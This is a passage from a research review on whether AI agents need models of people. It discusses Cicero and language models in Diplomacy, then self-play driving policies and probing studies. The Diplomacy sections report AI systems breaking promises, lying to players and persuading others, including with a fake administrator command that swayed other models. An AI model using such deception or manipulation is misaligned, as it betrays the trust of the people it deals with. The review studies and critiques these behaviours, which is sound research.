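Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partner". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes this, citing messages from Cicero's games. Playing France in one game, Cicero made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. It finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. In another case, Cicero broke an agreement with Russia by attacking, then sent a message explaining why. It also implied to a human player that it had a girlfriend, which the survey calls a bald-faced lie.

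These examples are real, but they reflect more than one kind of failure. Cicero is designed to base its messages about the current turn on the orders it plans when it writes them. The plan can change after the next message arrives, and the filter may then stop Cicero from warning the player it made a promise to. A promise could therefore match the plan when Cicero made it and still mislead the recipient by the end of the turn.

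Promises about later turns had no such connection to a plan, because Cicero chose orders only for the current turn. The part of an intent that covered later turns came from the model that imitated people, so a promise about next year reflected what a person in that position might do. If the commitment in the survey's first example was of this kind, neither "premeditated" nor "honest" fits, because Cicero had no plan to break the promise or to keep it.

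Intents cover only orders, so they could not make the dialogue model truthful about anything else, such as missed messages or a girlfriend. Such remarks probably came from the training data, since *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) warns that the training messages may include personal conversations.

Some contradictions were also plain errors. The experts judged 7% of unfiltered messages inconsistent with Cicero's plan. In a separate test, the filter for such contradictions caught 65% of them while removing 24% of all messages. A rough estimate from these figures is that about 3% of the messages Cicero sent contradicted its plan, or around four in a typical game. The estimate is rough because the two tests used different messages and Cicero had other filters too.

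The filter that checks a message's effect on Cicero's position is the most relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation. It uses a human model to predict how people will respond to a message, and Cicero withholds the message if that response would hurt its position. The designers added the filter to stop Cicero from telling players that it was about to attack them, which any competent player would avoid. But the filter also meant that Cicero's human model helped determine which true statements people received.

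### Strategy or communication?

Cicero's league score doesn't show whether it won through good negotiation or good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games, each between seven copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In a third of the games, the three sent ordinary English. In another third, only the content about game actions got through. In the rest, the researchers replaced the messages with random ones from old human games.

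Meaningful messages made little difference. The better of the two conditions, actions only, added 0.2 supply centres over random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. However, copies of Cicero share a planning method and probably predict one another well without messages. Messages might matter more with a human partner, whose plans are harder to guess.

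Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the remaining places. The people knew that bots were playing. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 places, so they would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero also finished with more supply centres on average than people did in all seven positions, though its lead ranged from 0.2 centres as Italy to 6.9 as Austria.

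Before each round of messages, players entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers counted a player as persuaded if the final orders included a move that someone had suggested and the original plan did not contain. They counted a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move and then did not make it. A program found both by translating messages into a formal description of the moves they mentioned.

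| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |

On these figures, Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The evidence that people were more deceptive is weak. Only 51% of the broken commitments that the program flagged were real, and it missed 29% of the real ones in the sample. It also could not detect a false promise of alliance that mentioned no particular move. Cicero sent about twice as many messages per player as people did, which lowers its rate per message. Per player, the counts were nearly equal, at 1.3 broken commitments for each copy of Cicero and 1.4 for each person.

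The players marked each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. They suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. But they were poor judges, correctly spotting only five lies among 2,276 messages between people. They also lied to Cicero more often than to one another, in 5.3% of messages compared with 2.0%.

The persuasion result is more reliable, since 81% of the successes the program flagged were real. But it may partly reflect how people treat bots, because players who suspected Cicero and lied to it more often may also have been less willing to take its advice, whatever it wrote. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players could reliably identify Cicero by the end of a game, with an F-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. However, about two-thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so labelling every opponent as Cicero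 would have scored about 0.8 on the usual definition. In the league, where players had no warning, distrust of bots would have been weaker and Cicero might have been more persuasive.

The two experiments suggest that Cicero's success came more from its moves than from its messages. Its strategic strength still depended on a human model, because its planning module predicted people's orders from human data and was trained to stay close to human play.

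### Language models with no Diplomacy training

Duffy and colleagues tested language models that had not been trained to play Diplomacy, so the models relied on what they had already learned about people from text. The researchers gave them a written description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The score adds up the years survived, the final number of supply centres and a bonus for winning early.

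OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2 ± 3.1, just ahead of Kimi-K2 at 40.6 ± 3.7. Small models scored around 30. Between 6 and 14% of orders were invalid, and small models often wasted turns by ordering units to hold. Prompts that urged aggressive play increased Devstral-Small's wins as France from three in ten games to nine, so the scores partly depend on how the researchers worded the prompts.

Being able to negotiate did not always help a model. When Duffy and colleagues turned messages off, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points, which could easily be chance, to 3.1. Other players had regarded o3 unusually warmly for its size, and the researchers suggest that it was reluctant to take territory from its friends. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, also ended up with far fewer supply centres when it could negotiate, and suggests that the volume of conversation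 disrupted its planning. In both cases the model may have had plenty of information about other players and still played worse because it had to negotiate with them.

There is little evidence about what these models predict about one another. After each round of messages, Duffy and colleagues' system recorded how each model rated every other player, from enemy to ally. Almost all the models came to rate the others as enemies as their own territory grew. That is a sensible expectation, since players tend to gang up on a leader, but the researchers did not report how well the ratings predicted anyone's next orders. Kimi-K2 also wrote aggressively to weak opponents and much less so to strong ones. Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign of opponent modelling, though a model that became more polite when it was losing would behave the same way.

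The models often broke their promises. Over eight games for each of four models, two copies of GPT-4o identified what the model had promised and judged whether its next orders kept to it. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi-K2. The models broke 10 to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 66 to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit. Duffy and colleagues see an emerging sense of which promises would put the models at a disadvantage if kept. But support orders are also hard to write correctly, and models often got them wrong. Because the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, they may have counted some of these mistakes as betrayals.

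*SPIN-Bench* reports that more than 98% of the models' messages matched their stated aims. The two results are compatible because a model can be open about its aims and still not do what it promised.

Popular accounts of Duffy and colleagues' project make stronger claims. Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025) reports that the best models learned to lie and betray. The launch note on Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* credits o3's wins to manipulation and adds that Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. These accounts may describe memorable games fairly, but the measurements do not show that deception wins. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke far fewer promises than Kimi-K2 and scored only about a point less, well within the margin of error.

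Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion by setting up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then telling the model playing Turkey which method to use to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A message posing as an administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these and shifted opinions more than twice as far. Every target was a copy of Mistral-Small, and a person would be unlikely to obey a message just because it claimed to be a command. What works on a language model may therefore be a poor guide to what works on people, even though the model learned from human text.

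*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people more directly. The researchers took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games and had three fairly small models write a reply in place of one player. Another language model marked each message for eight tactics, such as apologising, giving reasons or discussing moves. All three models handled reassurance and personal thoughts differently from people. After training on 18,420 human messages from turns in which the sender had gained supply centres, the models came closer to human players in their use of compliments, apologies and friendly remarks, but still differed in reassurance and personal thoughts.

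General text had evidently not taught these models everything about how Diplomacy players talk, so human data from the game still added something. Li and colleagues did not have the models play full games, so it is unknown whether that data would help them win. Human players who used more of the eight tactics tended to gain more centres (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). But use of the tactics also correlated closely with message length, and players in a strong position may simply have more to write about.

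None of these experiments put an untrained language model against people, or against Cicero in the full game. The models are also more than a year old. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, had newer models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a secret team tries to avoid discovery. Models on the secret team carried out joint schemes with creative bluffs, and their opponents pooled information to expose them, though Patel found limits in the models' long-term strategy. The opponents were also AI models, so how well such bluffs would work on people remains untested.

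## Driving policies trained without human driving data

Several driving policies that learned only among copies of themselves have matched or beaten planners built with human driving data, at least in simulation. In Diplomacy, by contrast, self-play gave DORA conventions that didn't suit human players, even though drivers also rely on conventions, such as keeping to one side of the road and letting traffic on the main road go first. The policies' designers did not train them to predict other drivers, so any model of other drivers inside them is implicit.

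### One network for every road user

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator built at Apple to train driving policies entirely by self-play. One neural network controls all the cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world, up to 150 in total. The network receives the size and handling of whatever it is controlling, so it can drive a truck and a bicycle differently. The pedestrians obey the same equations of motion as the cars, so they are in effect very small, agile vehicles.

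Each agent tries to earn as much reward as it can for itself. It gets 1 point for reaching each waypoint on its route, and it loses points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights, accelerating harshly and driving against the direction of its lane. The simulator draws most of the weights on these terms at random for each agent. A collision at v metres per second, for example, costs

α + 0.1v,

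where α can be anything from 0 to 3. At 5 metres per second, a collision costs the most reckless agent 0.5 points, which is half of what it earns for a waypoint. It costs the most careful agent 3.5 points. The result is a wide range of driving styles. Some agents are cautious, others are likely to run red lights, and a few will drive into oncoming traffic.

An agent sees the positions, sizes, directions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, but not where they are going or how their rewards are weighted. It therefore has to drive in a way that works whether the car ahead is careful or reckless. Because the network has no memory, it can't adjust to a particular driver over time the way AlphaExploitem could adjust to a poker opponent over many hands. It can allow for a driver's recklessness only while that driver's current position or speed reveals it.

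The designers also programmed up to 5% of agents to occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% to sometimes brake hard for no reason.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost under $5 per million km, or less than $8,000 in total. Agents learned some skills late. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 3 million km of training, agents in the left lane still sometimes failed to merge, and every agent got through reliably only after about 90 million km.

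### Scores in simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three public benchmarks without training it on any of them. Each benchmark is scored out of 100.

| Benchmark | Other cars | Gigaflow | Best earlier planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three sets of routes | Rule-based, with staged hazards | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan | Rule-based, following lane centres | 93.8 | 92.2 |
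| Waymax | Rule-based, following recorded paths | 99.2 | 94.3 at most |

The nuPlan and Waymax scenes begin from recordings of real traffic, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the policy as driving "amidst human drivers". But once a scene starts, a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) decides how the other cars speed up and slow down:

acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²].

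Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v is its speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* is the gap it needs for safety. A car at half its target speed, with twice the gap it needs, accelerates at (1 − 1/16 − 1/4)a, or about 0.69a. As the gap closes, the last term grows and the car brakes. In nuPlan, the pedestrians repeat their recorded movements whatever the test car does.

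None of these tests included a live person, so they can't show whether a system can do a job among people while knowing little about them, which is the case that would distinguish Kumar and Garrabrant's view from Shah's.

The nuPlan benchmark doesn't require much anticipation either. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, point to PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that assumes every other vehicle will keep its current velocity for the next four seconds. It scores 92.1, less than two points below Gigaflow.

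Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also reviewed the policy's collisions. In nuPlan, it had 15 in 1,118 scenes. Nine came from faulty data, such as another road user appearing inside the test car. In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stopped or swerving to avoid them, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers blamed 55.6% of these on the rule-based cars and 41.7% on scenes that began with the test car already in a collision, usually with a pedestrian. They judged only the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. They were grading their own system, but they released videos of every collision so that others could check. Because pedestrians don't usually walk into a stationary car, the review also shows how little the test traffic resembles people.

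In another test, the policy shared the road with copies of itself, all set to drive carefully, and averaged 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with worse drivers than those copies.

A separate benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, measures how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for recorded human driving and 0.50 for a policy that keeps everyone stationary. On the floor-and-ceiling scale that Garg uses for probes, with the stationary policy at 0% and recorded human driving at 100%, Gigaflow scores 53% and the best listed system trained on recordings scores about 71%. The measure is imperfect, since adding a little random jitter to every position raised Gigaflow's score by 0.02. Pedestrians in this test followed a separate simple rule,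 so the score doesn't measure whether the policy can walk like a person.

### Human information in maps and rewards

A driving policy can pick up information about people without any recordings of human driving. Kumar and Garrabrant observed that tasks themselves contain information about people. Roads are a good example because people designed them for human use.

Gigaflow's eight training maps depict artificial towns, but they have the structure of real roads. Each lane has a direction, stop lines show where to wait at lights, and the network receives the distance to its destination along the permitted lanes. Since most drivers stay in their lanes most of the time, a policy can predict a good deal about where they will go from the map.

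*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of the same name, built at Applied Intuition, that trains driving policies by self-play on maps of real cities. Wu and colleagues trained one policy only on maps of American cities, where traffic keeps right, and tested it on a map of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It scored 0.747 for realism, compared with 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. They credit the varied conditions in training. But the Singapore map also marks the direction of every lane, so the policy didn't need to know which side people there drive on.

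In Diplomacy, two allies can't tell from the board whether people would rather attack in the north or the south, so an agent has to learn that from people, but on the road, lane markings settle many of the equivalent questions. The training maps don't have to be realistic. In the same set of experiments, a policy trained on just five artificial towns averaged 0.720 for realism, compared with 0.731 for the best policy trained on real maps.

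The rewards contain human information too. Daphne Cornelisse and colleagues, in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, count nine individually tuned reward terms in Gigaflow. They warn that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow's comfort penalty starts at an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, which is a judgement about what passengers will tolerate. Its designers also limited red lights to 10 seconds during training. Training gives later rewards less weight, so a longer wait could have taught the agents to run the light despite the penalty.

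Engineers can also add information when they decide how the finished policy should drive. The reward weights are inputs to the network, so changing them changes the driving style without retraining. Wu and colleagues chose settings to suit each planning benchmark, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest tuning the weights to match an ideal recorded driver. This resembles selecting between versions of a system, which Kumar and Garrabrant thought would exert weaker pressure than training.

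Most of this information concerns how people want cars to be driven. It helps a policy predict human drivers to the extent that they drive that way, but it doesn't cover what they do when no rule applies or when they ignore the rules.

### Right of way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's approach on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to deploy a self-driving car. They had far less computing power. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and their main policy trained on 57 years of driving. It scored 96.4 on Waymax but only 17 to 29 on the three sets of CARLA routes, where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99. Some of its failures may come from too little training, but the tests still show which traffic rules a policy can learn from the map and rewards.

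The policy followed rules well when the lane layout showed them. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, and it moved to the correct lane in all but one. However, it usually changed lanes only one to three seconds before a left turn, which might alarm other drivers.

The policy, however, showed no clear sign of following right-of-way rules. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car behind a give-way line on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenes and the side-road car in only 41%, a split close enough to even that it could have arisen by chance. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, the outcome changed in just one scene. Something else must determine which car goes first, perhaps their exact positions and speeds.

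The copies evidently had their own way of handling junctions, different from the one people use. The policy's rewards would suggest this, because training didn't penalize crossing a give-way line. This doesn't mean the policy would crash into people. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 occasions when it ran a stop sign in CARLA, where the other cars follow their own rules. In 62% of them, there was no vehicle it needed to give way to. In 24%, it did give way, but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

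Sisask and colleagues also tested the policy at crosswalks. When a pedestrian stood waiting at the roadside, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. In the same scenes with the pedestrian already walking across, it stopped in 14%, drove behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut in front in 15%. They count driving behind as yielding, so by their measure the car yielded to moving pedestrians in 85% of scenes, much more often than to waiting ones, even though it stopped for them less often.

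The training pedestrians may explain this, because they followed fixed paths and never reacted to a car, so passing close behind them was safe. A real pedestrian might hesitate or step back. The policy had apparently learned how scripted pedestrians move. It received no labels identifying pedestrians and had to recognize them by their size and speed.

Rules written as penalties can also fail in ways a human driver would find absurd. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations in CARLA. About 84% arose because CARLA and their own simulator define a violation differently. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get around the end of the stop line, because the training penalty applied only to crossing the line itself.

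### Traffic the policy hasn't met

The Tartu cars at the junctions were copies of one another, so they may have cooperated in ways that other drivers don't. Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to measure how planners perform when the surrounding traffic changes. They selected 1,000 highly interactive scenes from Waymo's recordings, using signs such as crossing paths and near misses. In each scene, the planner under test drives one car and a separate model controls the others. The planner scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it earns up to 100 for driving smoothly and keeping to its lane.

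The self-play planner learned from a reward that covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal. The table compares it with SMART, a network trained to imitate recorded human driving, and with two planners that follow hand-written rules, listed last.

| Planner | Among copies of the self-play planner | Among IDM cars | Among replayed human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
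| SMART | 33.3 | 27.7 | 37.7 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the self-play planner had overfitted to its training partners. The first row seems to support them, but all four planners did better among the self-play cars than among IDM cars, so the self-play cars may simply be easier to drive with. The self-play planner lost 22% of its score when the traffic switched to IDM cars, while the rule-based planners lost 17% and 27%. The rule-based planners had no training partners, so overfitting can't explain their losses. The self-play planner did lose more points, 12.8 compared with 5 or 6 for each of the others, but it also started from a higher score.

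The collision figures are stronger evidence. The self-play planner caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, at any stage of training that the researchers checked. Its rate of at-fault collisions was about ten times as high among IDM cars, and did not fall steadily over 100 billion steps of experience. The gap was even larger for a second version with a more detailed reward. More practice with copies of itself evidently didn't prepare either version to drive among other kinds of cars.

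The result with replayed traffic has a serious confound, although it looks like the most direct evidence about people. A replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the planner does, whereas a human driver would usually brake if another car pulled out in front. The score of 38.8 therefore reflects both how well the planner anticipates human behaviour and how well it copes with cars that can't respond to it.

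Replay also favours planners that drive like the person they replace. The recorded drivers had already adjusted to that person, slowing down to let them in or leaving them a gap. A planner that follows a similar path at a similar speed will still have that gap, even if it can't predict what other drivers will do. This may be why SMART was the only one of the four to score highest in replayed traffic.

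These results also do not show that Gigaflow has the same weakness. The self-play planner in BehaviorBench trained without randomised reward weights, so its partners all had the same priorities. It scored 67.2 on nuPlan, far below Gigaflow's 93.8. Distelzweig and colleagues regard randomised weights as an effective but resource-intensive remedy for overfitting.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

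Cornelisse and colleagues added a small amount of human data instead of more elaborate rewards. They first trained behavioural clones on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of recorded driving, all of it from experts manually driving Waymo's cars. They then trained policies by self-play, using a clone as the anchor policy and a simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

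The method is closely related to the one behind Diplodocus. If π is the policy being trained and τ is the anchor, training adds the penalty

λ D(τ‖π), with λ = 0.075.

D is the KL divergence from piKL with the two policies in the opposite order, so the penalty is largest when the anchor often takes an action that the policy rarely takes. Training applied this penalty in the situations the policy reached during self-play, so a small set of recordings could influence the policy far beyond the scenes they came from.

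The researchers trained each policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics processor. They then tested it in 10,000 new scenes, where it drove one car while all the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

| Human driving data | Recorded actions the clone predicted | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without either |
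|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 23.4% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 36.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 48.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 52.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, the policy caused about a third as many collisions as one trained without any. It also caused fewer than SMART, which had an at-fault rate of 1.6% after training on 52 days of human driving. Its collisions also tended to be less severe. In a separate analysis of at-fault crashes, 23.3% involved a speed change of more than 15 miles per hour when the policy was trained without an anchor to human driving, compared with 2.0% when it was trained with one.

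However, the overall success rate hardly changed. The policy trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road more than twice as often as the one trained without any, which cancelled out the gain from fewer collisions. The trade may well be worthwhile, since leaving the road is presumably less dangerous than a high-speed crash. But the human data mostly changed how the policy failed, and only the larger amounts clearly raised the success rate.

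The baseline also uses some human information, because every policy in the comparison trained in scenes whose starting positions and destinations came from real recordings, whereas Gigaflow and TerraZero generate both at random.

### A model of people or a change of habits?

Thirty minutes of driving data seems too little to train a detailed model of human drivers. The clone trained on it predicted only 36% of recorded actions exactly and successfully finished only 37% of the replayed scenes, compared with 53% and 67% for the clone trained on 30 hours. The policies trained using these clones had at-fault rates of 0.7% and 0.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that the policies did not need an accurate human model.

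The penalty also acts only on the policy's own choices, by rewarding the policy for driving as the clone would. No part of the training requires the policy to predict what another driver will do. This makes it more likely that the recordings steered self-play towards human habits, much as the fixed proposals did for HumanDNVI-NPU in Diplomacy.

One of those habits may be driving more slowly. Early rewards count for more than late ones in training, which favours fast driving, and the policies finished their trips in an average of 3.8 seconds without an anchor, compared with 6.4 seconds with one. Without an anchor, their average error relative to the recorded driver's position was 13.3 metres along the direction of travel but only 2.4 metres to the side, so they mostly followed the right route much too fast. With an anchor, the errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. In the videos, the anchored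 policies also appear to leave larger gaps and give way more at junctions, which speed alone would not explain as easily.

Training a policy with a simple speed penalty and no human recordings would help to separate these explanations. If it caused as few collisions as a policy trained with recordings, the recordings would have added little beyond slower driving.

The replay test favours policies that drive more like the original driver, because the replayed cars had adjusted to that person. Such a policy should have fewer collisions with them, whether or not it has a better model of how they behave. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly in replayed traffic, and these caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of scenes. The rate rose to 0.8 to 1.2% when the same policies drove among copies of themselves. A very low collision rate in replay can therefore come partly from learning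 to avoid cars that never react.

The policy could still have an implicit human model. During training, the other cars were copies of the policy trained with the same penalty, so it practised among drivers that had become somewhat more human-like and may have learned what to expect from them. Researchers could test this by applying the penalty only to the other cars. Any improvement would then have to come from anticipating those cars or learning to fit in with them.

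### Scripted drivers instead of recordings

TerraZero uses no recordings of human driving. *TerraTransfer* (2026), which describes another use of the simulator, states that training uses road geometry from nuPlan's maps but none of the recorded paths, starting positions, destinations or human actions. Like Gigaflow, TerraZero randomises the reward weights of its agents. It also adds scripted road users, including IDM cars with default, assertive and cautious settings, cars driven by a planner similar to PDM-Closed, pedestrians who cross in groups, and jaywalkers. The roads also contain parked cars, crashed cars and construction zones.

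These characters also bring in information about humans, because IDM is a simple explicit model of how drivers follow one another, and someone had to decide what an assertive driver or a jaywalker does. The characters resemble the maniacs and calling stations that Murgoci and colleagues wrote for their poker program. TerraZero uses hand-designed rewards and characters instead of recordings of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues used half an hour of such recordings so that they wouldn't have to design elaborate rewards.

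The resulting policy scored 94.2 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. It scored 70.9 on InterPlan, a set of 80 nuPlan scenes altered to include hazards such as accidents, roadworks and jaywalkers. The best earlier planner, which was rule-based, scored 63.7 on InterPlan, and the self-play planner from BehaviorBench scored 42.1. Self-play without human recordings can evidently produce a policy that handles unusual situations well.

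But both benchmarks surround the policy with IDM cars, which it drove among throughout training, so neither tests it in unfamiliar traffic. Wu and colleagues also note that InterPlan's situations resemble scenes the policy had already practised. Testing it in BehaviorBench's range of traffic would better show whether variety in training prevents overfitting.

Wu and colleagues did test some less thoroughly trained policies among replayed human traffic. As in the other replay tests, the human drivers could not react to the policy. Each scene was scored by the lowest of four safety scores, so the results aren't comparable with the at-fault rates that Cornelisse and colleagues report. The averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.74 out of 1 and hardly depended on which maps a policy had trained on.

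They also trained a version of TerraZero to control every road user in a scene and measured its realism on the 2024 Waymo challenge. The table compares it with SPACeR, a self-play method that pulls its policy towards a model trained on human driving, and with CAT-K, which learns directly from recordings. Wu and colleagues give no CAT-K score for pedestrians and cyclists.

| Method | Use of human driving data | Realism, vehicles | Realism, pedestrians and cyclists | Closest simulated path, vehicles |
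|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | None | 0.740 | 0.688 | 6.1 m away |
| SPACeR | As an anchor | 0.741 | 0.729 | 4.1 m away |
| CAT-K | Direct training | 0.766 | – | 1.5 m away |

The last column gives the average distance between the path a vehicle actually took and the closest of 32 simulated attempts. TerraZero did much worse on this measure than the methods that used human data, although its overall realism for vehicles almost equalled SPACeR's. Its cars moved in broadly plausible ways but poorly predicted what a particular driver would do next.

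For pedestrians and cyclists, TerraZero trailed SPACeR on realism as well. This may be because lanes and traffic rules are much more helpful for predicting where a car will go than where someone on foot will. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since SPACeR used separately configured runs for vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists, while TerraZero used a single policy for all of them.

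## What driving policies represent about the vehicles around them

A driving policy can score well while representing very little about other road users. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed all of the planners' perception of the scene, and common measures of planning quality hardly changed. The planners could do almost as well using only their own car's speed and recent motion. Researchers therefore have to look inside the network to find out whether a policy represents the vehicles around it.

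Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained networks only to drive, then used linear probes to check whether the networks represented where nearby vehicles would go next. They also used interventions to check whether this information affected the networks' own plans.

### Two policies and a forecaster

One policy, with 1.4 million parameters, is a behavioural clone of recorded drivers and receives the five most recent moments of a scene, spaced a tenth of a second apart. The other, with 1.2 million parameters, learned by self-play and receives only the current moment. Its training follows the method in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025), in which cars were rewarded for reaching a destination and penalised for collisions and leaving the road.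 If either policy models other vehicles, it does so implicitly.

For comparison, Jeon and colleagues probed SMART, which its designers trained to predict the paths of many vehicles at once, so its model of other vehicles is explicit.

All three networks used nine-second scenes from Waymo's recordings. For the two policies, the researchers left out scenes with traffic lights or overpasses, which their simulator couldn't handle, and kept about 90,000. They trained versions of the clone on 100 to 80,000 scenes and versions of the self-play policy on 100 to 10,000. In new scenes, the clone trained on the most data had a vehicle collision rate of 7.3%, compared with 2.3% for the self-play policy.

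Whether a prediction concerns people depends on who is driving the other cars. The clone learned from recordings of human traffic, so a probe that reads out the next positions of the cars around it captures information about human drivers. In self-play, one network controls up to 64 vehicles in a scene, and Jeon and colleagues describe the data for that policy's probes as self-play trajectories. The policy is therefore predicting copies of itself, although each copy's start and end points are those of a human driver.

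### Reading where a car will be

The probe divides the area around the policy's car into an 8 × 8 grid and predicts which cell a nearby vehicle will occupy 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds later. In the researchers' maps of the results, each cell is 12.5 metres square. Jeon and colleagues trained a matching probe on the raw input and report the difference between the two probes' macro F1 scores, much as Garg subtracts a floor. Macro F1 combines misses and false alarms for each cell, then averages over the cells, so rarely occupied cells count as much as busy ones.

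The table shows how many percentage points the network's activations added to the raw-input score.

| Training scenes | Clone, 1 second ahead | Clone, 4 seconds ahead | Self-play, 1 second ahead | Self-play, 4 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Both policies encoded some information about other vehicles without being explicitly trained to. The clone's gain at one second more than tripled between 100 and 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, but its gain at four seconds stayed small. SMART's gain at one second was similar to the largest clone's and held steady up to four seconds, as one might expect of a network trained to forecast.

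The self-play policy had a larger gain than the clone after only 100 scenes, but by 10,000 scenes its gains at three and four seconds were close to zero. Between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, its collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3% even as its longer forecasts became harder to decode. Over the same range, probes for the policy's own future position gained more over the raw input, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that the network was prioritizing its own plan. They also trained the probes for larger versions on more examples, which can improve the raw-input probe and so shrink the difference. This may explain part of the drop in the longer-range gains.

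The clone shows a similar shift between its layers. Its earlier layers generally held more readable information about other vehicles than its later ones. Once the training data reached 5,000 scenes, the later layers held more readable information than the earlier ones about the clone's own position one second ahead.

The gains also varied by manoeuvre. At one second, the activations of the largest clone added 11.5 percentage points of accuracy for straight driving, 8.3 for turns and 5.2 for reversing. The self-play policy trained on 10,000 scenes gained 8.2 points for straight driving and 3.5 for turns. Turning and reversing are harder to predict, but they are also rarer. Straight driving and a mixed category of unclassified movements make up more than 80% of the recordings, and reversing less than 1%.

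More data helped the policies filter out irrelevant traffic. With 100 scenes, the probe's advantage hardly depended on how far away a vehicle would be one second later. With 10,000 or more, it was clearly larger for vehicles that would be close by then. Among nearby vehicles, however, the advantage extended to those moving away as well as those approaching, even though an approaching car usually matters more.

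### Is it more than physics?

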